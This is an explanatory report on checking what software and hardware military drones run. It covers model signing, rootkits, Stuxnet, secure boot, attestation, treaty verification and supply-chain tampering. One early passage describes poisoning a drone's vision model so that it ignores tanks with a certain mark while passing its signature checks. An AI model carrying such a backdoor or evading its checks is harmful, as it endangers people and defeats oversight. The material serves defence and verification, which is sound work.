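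A software bill of materials lists a component with a hidden backdoor under its usual name. Before Andres Freund found the backdoor in XZ Utils, an army with a perfect bill of materials would have seen the name and the latest version number, with no known vulnerabilities. The list would have helped only after he found it.

### Signed models and poisoned models

Formats for AI bills of materials add entries for the model, any earlier model it started from, the datasets and the training software. Developers can also sign the model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes, so a change to any file invalidates the signature.

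This protects the drone's weights between the training laboratory and the aircraft. It can also stop the army from loading models from strangers. Cesarano and Monperrus write that in February 2024 researchers found about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious code that ran as soon as someone loaded them. That code was ordinary software packed into the model file, and a scanner can find it.

A poisoned model, one whose training data an attacker has altered to plant a backdoor, is harder to catch. Suppose an attacker adds 500 altered pictures to a set of a million before the manufacturer downloads it. The bill of materials correctly names the dataset and gives the hash of all 1,000,500 pictures. The manufacturer trains the model and signs the weights. The drone will ignore tanks that carry a certain mark, but the model passes the checks on its bill of materials, hashes and signature because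 none of them examines how it behaves.

Repeating the training is not a reliable way to check how a model was made. A processor that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.6000000000000001 or 0.6, depending on the order, and GPUs often add numbers in a different order each time. These differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs end with different weights even when nobody has tampered with either. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a matching hash gives no evidence of whether the developer trained a model as its records describe. They add that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent the ancestry of AI models, which may combine several earlier models from different organisations.

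That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for a small model like the drone's. Engineers can train it twice and get identical weights by keeping the same random choices, hardware and order of calculation, although this slows training. An independent laboratory could then retrain the model to confirm that the weights came from the stated data and code. It would not discover the 500 altered pictures, because it would train on them too.

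### What US rules require

US rules on software records have loosened for civilian agencies while military requirements have grown. After SolarWinds, an executive order of May 2021 promoted bills of materials, and from 2022 the White House budget office required suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. In January 2025 President Biden ordered that suppliers also submit evidence for these declarations. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025. In memorandum M-26-05 of January 2026, the budget office also dropped the government-wide declaration and let each agency decide what to ask of its suppliers. Agencies may still require a bill of materials.

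Weapons fall under separate rules for national security systems. In August 2024 the Army adopted a policy that requires bills of materials in most new software contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon started its Software Fast Track programme to approve software faster by examining suppliers' bills of materials and independent security assessments. The defence act passed by Congress in December 2025 required the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI that covers model tampering and supply-chain attacks. The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 added a requirement to protect automated build systems as critical infrastructure.

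The rules on signatures take effect on 1 January 2027, when new national security purchases must start using quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, and an executive order of June 2026 moved the deadline for the wider federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The Pentagon is also looking for quantum-resistant encryption that it can install by the end of 2029 without changing hardware, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Urge Post-Quantum Cryptography Action* reports. Such software could protect a drone's radio messages but could not repair a signature check in permanent memory. Buyers who leave quantum-resistant protection out of their purchases may therefore face "costly hardware replacement", the NSA warns in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

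## How rootkits hide, and how to check what is running

Signatures and build records can verify a file only until the drone installs it. They can't show what is on the drone a month later, after dozens of flights and a repair. Querying the drone is an unreliable way to find out, because if someone has altered its software, the altered software may produce the answer.

### Levels of privilege

A processor lets some software do more than other software. An ordinary program, such as the one that draws the map at the ground station, can't read the disk or use the radio directly. It has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can also read and change every program's memory. Firmware is a layer below the kernel and starts it.

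Each level gets its information from the level below. Suppose a technician runs a program that hashes the drone's control code, and an attacker has altered both the control code and the kernel:

1. The program asks the kernel for the contents of the control-code file.
2. The altered kernel recognises the request and returns a clean copy that the attacker has kept for this purpose.
3. The program hashes the clean copy and gets the approved value.
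4. The processor goes on running the altered copy.

A rootkit is malicious software that gains deep control of a system and conceals its presence. The name comes from "root", the traditional name of the most powerful account on Unix computers. A rootkit can remove its own name from lists of files and running programs. A checking program on an infected system can therefore work correctly and still give a worthless result.

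The technician can bypass the altered kernel by starting the computer from a trusted disk, or by removing the memory chip and reading it on another machine. Both methods can only be used when the drone is on a workbench.

### Why reinstalling may not help

Reinstalling the operating system usually removes a rootkit in the kernel. A bootkit is harder to remove because it infects the start-up code that runs before the operating system, and can alter a newly installed kernel as that kernel loads. Reinstalling removes a bootkit only if it also replaces the start-up code.

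Reinstalling the operating system doesn't change the firmware, which is stored in a separate memory chip on the circuit board. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes the first rootkit found in use in UEFI, the standard type of firmware on modern PCs. Sednit, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, had written the rootkit into at least one victim's firmware chip. The rootkit put malware back on the disk each time the computer started, so it survived both a new operating system and a new disk. Sednit used parts of the LoJax malware against a few government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. Schneier notes in *New UEFI Rootkit* that Kaspersky later reported another firmware rootkit that also survives both changes.

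The technique also has commercial uses. In 2015 users discovered that firmware on some Lenovo PCs reinstalled the company's programs after a clean installation of Windows. Lenovo withdrew the feature after researchers found that attackers could exploit it.

To remove a firmware rootkit, technicians have to rewrite the chip, preferably with an external device, because the altered firmware might report that it has installed the new version without doing so. On the example drone, the usual repair from a laptop replaces the operating system, control code and model, but may leave the camera and radio firmware unchanged. Malware that comes back is not always a rootkit. The infection at Creech Air Force Base may have kept returning simply because portable drives carried it.

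### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. It is the best-documented case of software that damaged machinery while hiding the damage, and it is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It targeted industrial controllers, small computers that run valves and motors and have no screen or keyboard. It used different methods to deceive the engineers, who program the controllers from a Windows computer, and the operators, who watch the plant on separate displays.

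The engineers' programming software communicated with the controllers through one file. According to Symantec's *Exploring Stuxnet's PLC Infection Process*, Stuxnet replaced that file with its own version, which passed most requests on unchanged. If an engineer tried to view an infected part of a controller's program, the replacement file returned a clean copy. If the engineer wrote a new version to the controller, Stuxnet infected that too. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* calls this "essentially a rootkit for PLCs" (programmable logic controllers).

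What the operators saw depended on which of two attacks was running. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, analysed both in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The older attack closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. Before starting, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the controller's legitimate program, which passed them on to the control room. Alarms that relied on those readings did not go off.

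The newer attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It raised them from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them to 120 before bringing them back up. The attack suspended the controller's normal program while it ran, so any display connected to the controller would have kept showing the last speed stored in memory. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a frozen number would have looked right. Many accounts, including *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), wrongly attribute the older attack's replay of recorded readings to this one. The difference matters to defenders because an attacker can hide a change in a normally steady value with very little code.

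Langner thinks staff could have noticed the second attack by ear. Slowing 164 centrifuges almost to a stop and speeding them up again makes a difference that people can hear if they take off their protective headsets.

The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The usual figure of 1,000 centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which drew on reports by international nuclear inspectors. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. Over the following months it replaced about 1,000, and in one hall 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges were disconnected. Officials put normal breakage at up to 10% a year, which would be at most about 180 machines in two and a half months. Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

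Albright and colleagues called this a reasonable but unproven explanation. A bad batch of parts could also have caused the breakage. They could not confirm that the plant used the motor equipment Stuxnet looked for, and separate safety systems may have limited the harm. Langner says no outsider knows how many controllers were infected. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of an impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that the attack may even have helped Iran on balance.

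Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. That growth rules out a lasting halt, but it doesn't show how much Iran would have produced without Stuxnet. A temporary slowdown fits the evidence best. Stuxnet's concealment is much better established than the damage it did, because researchers could read the code that hid it.

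A second computer is not always an independent check. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage software from 2005 that altered precise engineering calculations by small amounts. It changed the calculation program as the computer read it from disk, leaving the stored file intact. It could also spread to other machines on the network, so an engineer who repeated the calculation on a colleague's computer might get the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS has not established what the sabotage was for. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports evidence that the software may be American. One of the software's files had been on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, for nearly ten years, and almost no scanner flagged it.

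### A drone that reports on its own health

Before each flight, the example drone sends the ground station a report with its software version, battery charge, motor temperatures and position. The control code writes that report. An attacker who has altered that code so that the drone ignores its boundary can also make the drone report a position inside the boundary.

The ground station can check for a replay by looking for sequences of readings that repeat exactly. Suppose a temperature reading varies at random among ten equally likely values each second. The chance that 21 readings in a row exactly repeat the previous 21 is one in 10²¹, so a loop like the one at Natanz would stand out. But an attacker can add false variation to the replayed readings, and the test doesn't work for a value that is normally constant.

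Soldiers could instead compare the reported position with a radar track, or with a small tracker that has its own battery, receiver and radio. The tracker should not take its updates from the drone's update server. Such comparisons catch false reports about things that someone can observe from outside, so they can't verify what software the drone is running.

### Secure boot

Secure boot checks each piece of software before it runs. On the drone it would work like this:

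1. At power-on, the processor runs a small program from permanent memory, which also holds the manufacturer's public key.
2. This program checks the signature on the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The boot loader checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks the control code and the model weights.

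If a check fails, the drone stops or loads a recovery copy. A bootkit fails the check at step 2 or 3, before it can interfere with anything.

The ground station is an ordinary PC, so the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) applies to it directly. A PC keeps a list of permitted keys and hashes and a list of forbidden ones. It runs a start-up program only if the program matches the permitted list and does not match the forbidden one. In some fast-start modes, it skips part of this check.

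Attackers and manufacturers have both undermined Secure Boot. Some companies shipped computers with keys meant only for testing, and some of the matching secret keys had become public. The BlackLotus bootkit used a flaw in a genuine Windows boot loader to turn off enforcement, but affected machines still showed Secure Boot as active. The fix was to block the flawed boot loaders by adding their hashes to a list of forbidden software, but on many devices the memory reserved for that list was too small to hold them all. A drone designed to last 20 years needs enough space in its list for the flawed boot loaders found over that time.

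### Measured boot

Measured boot doesn't block anything. It keeps a record of what the machine loaded, in a security chip that software can add to but not rewrite. On PCs this chip is called a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. Before each component runs, the component that loads it computes its hash and sends the hash to the chip, which updates the record:

new record = H(old record || H(component))

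H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Each record is used to compute the next, so the final value depends on every component and their order.

In a small example, each component has a two-digit hash. The chip joins the old record and the new hash into one number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new record. The record starts at 00. The approved boot loader has the hash 12, so the chip divides 0012 by 97 and the record becomes 12. The operating system has the hash 45, so the chip divides 1245 by 97 and the record becomes 81.

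Now suppose an attacker has altered the control code to release the weapon without the operator's approval. Its hash changes from 31 to 74:

| Component | Approved hash | Record | Hash on the altered drone | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Operating system | 45 | 81 | 45 | 81 |
| Control code | 31 | 80 | 74 | 26 |
| Model weights | 58 | 07 | 58 | 39 |

The model is genuine in both cases, but the final record is 39 instead of 07. The altered control code can't prevent this, because the operating system measured it before it ran. It also can't reset the record, because the chip only accepts additions until the next restart. With numbers this small, an attacker could restore the record to 07 by adding a component with the hash 84, because 3984 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 7. Real records are 256 bits long, which makes finding such a component infeasible.

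### Remote attestation

The record still has to reach someone outside the drone without being changed on the way. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes remote attestation as a cryptographic exchange that lets a trusted verifier check a distant system's software. Here the ground station is the verifier:

1. The ground station picks a random number, say 58,201, and sends it to the drone as a challenge.
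2. The drone's security chip signs the challenge together with the record, 39, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The drone also sends a log of the components it loaded and their hashes.
3. The ground station checks the signature and confirms that the answer contains 58,201.
4. It recalculates the record from the log, compares it with the signed one, and compares each hash in the log with the approved value.

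An accurate log lists 74 for the control code, where the approved value is 31. The ground station then keeps the drone out of service, and the technicians know which component to examine. If the attacker falsifies the log to list 31, the record recalculated from it is 07, which doesn't match the signed 39. Resending last week's correct answer also fails, because it contains last week's challenge.

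The log also makes ordinary maintenance easier. Two approved boot loaders, three operating systems, four versions of the control code and five models can produce 120 acceptable final records, but checking each logged component separately requires only 14 approved hashes.

Secure boot and attestation are separate functions, and an army needs to check that it has both. The NSA warns administrators not to assume that a computer with a TPM, or one that uses attestation, has Secure Boot turned on. The civilian project *CROSSCON* (2024), which develops security software for connected devices, plans to use attestation on agricultural drones, among other applications.

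Checking a large fleet takes more organisation. A scheme called SEDA verifies swarms by having the devices check their neighbours and combine the results. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) still predicts that managing keys and verifiers will be difficult at scale, and lists compromise of the attestation infrastructure among the attacks to guard against. For example, someone who can edit the ground station's list of approved hashes can add 74 to it.

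### What attestation can miss

Attestation confirms only that a drone loaded approved software. If someone altered the control code or poisoned the model before the army approved it, the drone will still pass attestation.

The record also covers each program only as it was loaded, so it misses any changes an attacker makes in memory afterwards. In 2004 and 2005, intruders did this to Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and tapped more than 100 phones, mostly those of senior officials. Their rootkit altered the exchange software while it was running and changed the command that engineers would have used to verify it. It was discovered only because the intruders installed a faulty update that stopped text messages from arriving. Restarting the drone before each flight clears such changes from memory but doesn't fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Some systems measure programs again while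 they run. This catches more changes but takes processing power, and it can't check data that changes constantly, because that data has no approved hash.

These checks assume that the security chip works. In 2017 researchers found that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, including some TPMs, had generated RSA keys that were far easier to break than they should have been. An attacker who calculates a drone's attestation key can sign any record, including a false one. A chip that someone altered before delivery could also sign false records.

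A drone behind a hill or under jamming can't answer a challenge from the ground station. If the station counts a missing answer as a failure, an enemy can ground drones with a jammer, but counting it as a pass would let altered software escape detection by not responding. The sensible compromise is to attest each drone over a cable shortly before launch, when jamming doesn't matter, and to accept that changes made in flight may go unnoticed until it lands.

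### Protecting captured drones

When armed drones crash in enemy territory, enemy engineers can take them apart. They may extract the model weights, look for vulnerabilities, or recover the attestation key and use it to pass off another computer as the drone. Each drone should therefore have its own key, which the army cancels when the drone is lost. If 1,000 drones shared one key, extracting it from one drone would make attestation worthless for all of them.

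Anti-tamper measures slow this work down. Designers can encrypt the stored software and keep the key in the security chip, which releases the key only if the boot record has the approved value. They can seal the circuit board in resin, or add sensors that erase the keys when someone opens the case. Software can also check itself for changes and stop working if it finds any, but no such method is provably secure, and each makes the program larger and slower. An enemy with a single captured drone may fail on its only attempt, but is more likely to succeed if it has 50 and can learn from each failure.

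These measures also make the drones harder to repair. A replacement circuit board has a new security chip without the old key, so a technician can't build one working drone from two damaged ones without help from whoever controls the keys. If each of 1,000 drones had to be opened four times a year, and technicians accidentally erased the keys 1% of the time, the army would lose the keys of about 40 drones a year. Engineers can reduce these problems by placing the battery, motors and propellers outside the protected case and by giving depots authorised equipment to restore keys, though that equipment then becomes a target for theft.

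Erasing the keys can also destroy evidence. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle and crashes, investigators will want to know what software it was running. A recorder that sends the signed boot record to the ground station before launch preserves some of that evidence even if the drone is never recovered.

### Proving it to other states

The methods described so far help an army check its own weapons. Under a treaty that required human approval of each attack, a state would have to convince its rivals that its weapons complied, which is harder. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, point out that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one could take no more than a software switch. They consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software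 contains no such option, and think states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

They propose checking afterwards that a person ordered a particular attack:

1. The operator's console records the data on the screen, the commands, codes identifying the operator and commander, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box" on the console, whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command.
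3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired. The command has to come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes and check that the boxes still work.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and compares its hash with the stored one.

The state keeps its tactics and software secret unless someone questions an attack, and even then it can choose which details to reveal. Each hash comes with a time, so a thief who stole the collected hashes could see when and how often a state attacks. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore slightly too optimistic when they write that the thief would learn nothing useful.

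A bigger weakness is that the record may already be false when the box seals it. A state could let the weapon choose its target and have an operator press the button when prompted, or feed the box a staged video. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove a particular person gave a command, and present their design as a first sketch. Their design would make cheating laborious, because the state would have to prepare a convincing false record for each attack before knowing which ones inspectors would question. It would not cover weapons the state never registered.

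With attestation, a weapon could sign a record of its software for foreign inspectors. The record would show whether the software had changed since last year, but not what it does. To learn that, inspectors would have to read the source code and test the model, which would also show them how the weapon finds its targets and how to deceive it. They would also have to trust a security chip chosen by the inspected state. If that state let them take the chip apart, it might reveal the secrets that its anti-tamper measures protect.

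The glass box avoids part of this problem because its design contains no military secrets. Inspectors could pick boxes at random and dismantle them. If a state had rigged 10 of its 100 boxes and inspectors took apart 20, they would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one rigged box.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann treat the records as one of several measures, alongside routine inspections of the places where states develop, test and store autonomous weapons. They also count on national intelligence services to notice any secret programme large enough to threaten other states. They argue that effective autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. That argument is stronger for a new swarm of aircraft than for the example drone, whose army could test an autonomous mode during ordinary flights and store it as one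 more software version.

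## Tampering with equipment before it is delivered

Secure boot and attestation both depend on hardware that the drone's owner did not make. If someone altered the processor before the army received it, the processor could skip the signature check and still report that every signature was valid.

An attacker could tamper with the example drone at several stages before the army unpacks it. Engineers design its chips, usually with ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. A factory, often on another continent, manufactures them. An assembler solders them onto circuit boards and loads the first firmware. A freight company then carries the finished drones, and some spare parts pass through several resellers. Far more people can open a parcel than can edit a chip design, but a change to the design affects every chip made from it.

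### Trojans, firmware, fakes and added devices

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to the circuitry of a chip. Engineers cannot remove it by updating or even replacing all the software. Altered firmware is easier to produce and to correct, because firmware is stored on a rewritable memory chip. A counterfeit part is one that the seller misrepresents, usually for profit. An added device, such as a hidden transmitter or an explosive charge, may leave the original chips and software unchanged.

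A hardware trojan can be very small. In a 2013 laboratory study, researchers at the University of Massachusetts and their partners examined Intel processors' random-number generator, which computers use to create secret keys. They changed the impurities in a few transistors so that parts of the circuit always gave the same output. In simulation, the generator still passed standard tests for randomness, but an attacker could find a key by trying about 4 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

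In 2016, a University of Michigan team had a factory make a working chip with a trojan in it. The trojan stores a little electric charge each time a certain rare event occurs in the processor, and the charge leaks away if the event stops. A program that causes the event many times in quick succession builds up enough charge to activate the trojan, which gives the program full control of the processor. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to activate the trojan by accident. The team thought a single employee at a chip factory could add such a circuit. No public evidence confirms that any weapon in service contains a hardware trojan.

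### The rigged cipher machines of Crypto AG

The longest-running known case of tampering before delivery involved Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) draws on internal histories from the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, to describe how the two agencies secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million.

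The NSA had already designed the inner workings of the company's first all-electronic model, released in 1967. One of its analysts had realised that a circuit could appear to produce an endless random stream of characters but in fact repeat itself at short intervals. Repetition is dangerous because it can let a codebreaker cancel out the secret stream. Suppose a machine encrypts by adding a secret digit to each digit of the message and keeping only the last digit of the sum:

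1. The message digit is 3 and the secret digit is 6, so the machine sends 9.
2. Later the stream repeats. The message digit is now 8 and the secret digit is 6 again, so the machine sends 4.
3. A codebreaker subtracts 4 from 9 and gets 5. Subtracting 8 from 3 also gives 5, if the codebreaker adds 10 to a negative result.

The secret digit therefore cancels out, so the difference between the encrypted digits equals the difference between the original ones. If the codebreaker can guess one message, perhaps because it opens with a standard greeting, they can use that difference to work out the other.

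Crypto AG made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. The two agencies agreed that the usual statistical tests must not detect the weaknesses, and that any weakness a customer did find had to look like a mistake. When Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War of 1982, a company adviser who secretly worked for the agencies blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

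The company's own engineers, who had access to the designs when most customers did not, came much closer to the truth. Two of them found that they could break one model by comparing only 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Another, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and the chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977.

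Switzerland was an exception. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates a parliamentary committee's finding that the Swiss authorities could inspect the machines they bought and even influence their design. The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold them a weak one. It concluded that a government can get such access only from suppliers that develop and manufacture in its own country. But buying from a Swiss company did not guarantee secure equipment. A second one, which the broadcaster SRF later named as Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to Swiss federal agencies, and officials learned of it some time between 2002 and 2008.

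Crypto AG is the confirmed case closest to tampering with a weapon's software, because the agencies changed how the machines computed. The customers lost secrecy, but the machines otherwise worked as advertised, so nobody had a malfunction to investigate.

### Routers opened in transit

The NSA has also altered the products of companies it did not control. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the agency's staff intercepted network equipment on its way to surveillance targets, installed hidden firmware, repacked the boxes and sent them on. Photographs published in 2014 show staff opening a box from the American manufacturer Cisco.

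This method did change software, and it needed no help from the manufacturer. An army could guard against it by reading the firmware of newly delivered drones with its own equipment and comparing the hash with one obtained separately from the manufacturer.

### The pagers supplied to Hezbollah

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Times of Israel, *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* (2024). Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told his cabinet in November 2024 that he had approved the operation, according to DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024).

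A thin, 6-gram sheet of explosive lay between two cells in each pager's battery pack. A strip of flammable material replaced the usual metal detonator, so X-rays did not reveal the bomb. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners when they arrived in February 2024 and found nothing suspicious. Schneier reports in *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies* that Israeli officials believe Hezbollah also took some apart.

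Measuring the battery's capacity might have worked better. The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the pack, so the pack held much less energy than a 35-gram battery should. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries drained quickly, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. It also had no genuine pack to compare them with, because Israeli agents had invented the model. They sold it under the name of a real Taiwanese brand and created online shops and forum posts to make it look established.

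Accounts of the electronics differ. In September a Lebanese security source said that Israel's Mossad had added a board that could receive a code (Arab News, *Israel planted explosives in Hezbollah’s Taiwan-made pagers, sources say*). Bomb experts who later reviewed the design for Reuters thought a spark inside the battery pack set off the charge. Something in the pager had to recognise the signal, but it is not publicly known whether the agents altered the firmware or used a separate circuit. Either way, the explosive caused the injuries. The operation is strong evidence that a spy agency can get a doctored product past a wary buyer, but very weak evidence about altered weapon software.

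### Explosive goggles for Russian drone operators

In February 2025 Russian Telegram channels posted pictures of booby-trapped goggles, which drone operators wear to see through the aircraft's camera. TWZ's *Explosive-Laden Goggles Sent To Russian FPV Drone Operators* (2025) relays their claim that each pair contained 10 to 15 grams of plastic explosive, which detonated when the wearer switched the goggles on. Volunteers had delivered the goggles as humanitarian aid without knowing what was inside. Soldiers became suspicious because the boxes showed faint signs that someone had opened them.

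A Ukrainian military intelligence source told The Kyiv Independent that the agency had bought and rigged the goggles (*Ukraine behind FPV goggles explosions in Russia, source claims*). The newspaper could not verify this, but Task & Purpose reports that Ukrainian officials confirmed the plot. It is much less clear whether anyone was hurt. Early Russian reports said that investigators had stepped in before any goggles exploded, but a Telegram channel quoted by Euromaidan Press (2025) said that about 80 had been delivered and at least eight operators injured.

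Russia's security service, the FSB, made a similar claim in November 2026. It said that a soldier in the Volgograd region had asked for two donated pairs of goggles to be checked, and that X-rays showed explosives in place of the cooling fans. Ukrainians dismiss this as a retelling of the 2025 case, according to Defence24's *Russians boast of intercepting „explosive goggles”. Reheated FSB story?*. Ynet's *Ukraine's 'pager operation'* reports that one Russian volunteer said some rigged goggles had reached the front, but did not know of any injuries.

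If the FSB's account is right, X-rays revealed the tampering because a missing fan is easy to see, while the explosive in the pagers looked like part of a battery. The goggles were also a poorer weapon because each pair exploded when its user switched it on, so the first explosion would warn everyone else. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone changed the goggles' software.

### Counterfeit parts

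Doctored parts in military equipment are probably much more often the result of fraud than of sabotage. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2011) used a definition of counterfeit electronics that includes both fakes and used parts sold as new. Workers in China harvest many of these parts from discarded electronics.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) identified about 1,800 cases of suspect parts in the US defence supply chain in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts from over 650 companies. It traced more than 100 of the cases to their source, and more than 70% of the suspect parts in those cases to China. Some suspect parts were on the mission computers of THAAD, a missile defence system. The Missile Defense Agency said that if those parts had failed, the missile would probably have failed too.

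Pentagon officials often did not know where parts came from. Suspect parts for a Navy helicopter's filters changed hands five times before reaching the subcontractor that built the filters. In all three cases the committee studied in depth, the Pentagon learned of the counterfeits only through the inquiry. Companies reported few cases, and a database for sharing such warnings received only 271 reports in two years.

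Auditors found the same problem when they bought military-grade parts through internet trading platforms. None of the 16 parts they obtained was legitimate, according to GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012). Some of the part numbers they ordered did not belong to any real product, but vendors supplied parts anyway.

The committee's conclusions concern fraud and unreliable equipment, and don't mention any parts built to spy or to fail on command. But a saboteur could use the same resellers, and a malicious chip that worked properly until triggered would be harder to catch than a worn-out one with a false label.

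### Disputed claims about chips and radars

In 2012 Skorobogatov and Woods seemed to supply the missing example of a real hardware backdoor. Their paper, *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported a hidden way into the ProASIC3, a military-grade chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. They said an attacker could read or reprogram the chip with a secret key that was the same in every chip of the family. No update could close the backdoor, because it was in the silicon.

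News stories blamed China for the feature. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever having said that China put it there. He adds that Microsemi, the American company that designed the chip, confirmed that the feature was a factory test interface. Microsemi had said publicly that it disabled this interface on all shipped chips and that nobody could enter it without the customer's passcode. The researchers replied that they could extract the passcode too.

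Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quotes another researcher who thought it highly improbable that the factory had added such a complex feature, and more likely that the designers had left in a debugging tool. This is the most plausible explanation. The feature could still help an enemy who captured a drone with such a chip to copy the chip's contents.

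The story of a "kill switch" in Syrian radar has even less support. Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in September 2007, and Syria's air defences did not stop them. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, recounted speculation that the radar contained commercial chips with a backdoor for turning the radar off remotely. Nobody has publicly produced such a chip, and jamming or an intrusion into the air-defence network would explain the defences' failure equally well.

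Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards from Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies. No altered board has appeared in public.

### How many units to inspect

Taking a drone apart is slow and may destroy it, so an army will usually inspect only a sample. If it picks 30 drones at random from a delivery of 100, and one of the 100 is altered, the chance that the sample includes the altered drone is 30%. If five are altered, the chance of picking at least one is:

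1 − (70/100 × 69/99 × 68/98 × 67/97 × 66/96) ≈ 84%

The first fraction is the chance that the first altered drone is among the 70 left uninspected, the second is the chance that the second altered drone is too, and so on. Sampling therefore works well only against an attacker who alters many drones. If just one drone were altered, the army would have to inspect 95 of the 100 to have a 95% chance of picking it.

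These figures assume that inspectors recognise every alteration they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one of five altered drones falls from 84% to about 56%. If they can't recognise any, even inspecting all 100 drones won't find the altered ones, just as Hezbollah's scanners would have passed every pager in the shipment.

How a test sample is chosen matters as much as its size. The Senate committee describes how a supplier in China picked 18 memory chips for a distributor of the defence company L-3 to test. The 18 passed, and the supplier then sold L-3 more than 10,000 chips that turned out to be counterfeit. If one chip in ten had been fake, a random sample of 18 would have had about an 85% chance of including a fake, but a sample chosen by the seller offers no such protection.

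### Tests on the chips themselves

Engineers can test a chip electrically without damaging it by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs, which exposes many worn or mislabelled parts. But a chip with a trojan that activates only when it receives a long secret code would almost certainly pass, as would software with a backdoor triggered the same way.

Engineers can also measure how much power the chip uses, because extra circuitry draws a little current even when idle. But if power use normally varies by 2% between genuine chips and the trojan adds 0.1%, a single measurement will not reveal it. Measuring small areas of the chip separately improves the chances of finding the trojan, and engineers need chips they know to be clean for comparison.

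Imaging can find smaller changes. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Bochum, Germany, photographed four chips under an electron microscope and compared the pictures with design files that differed from the real chips in 40 places. They found 37 of the differences, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit elements. But the examiners had to grind the chips down to photograph them, and they needed the design files, which chip companies rarely share. The method also would not detect a trojan already present in the approved design, because the pictures would match the files.

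X-ray methods under development can image a chip without destroying it. In 2019, their developers hoped to scan a square 0.3 millimetres across in under an hour at low resolution. At an hour per square, scanning a whole chip 10 millimetres wide would take more than six weeks.

### Trusted factories and traceable parts

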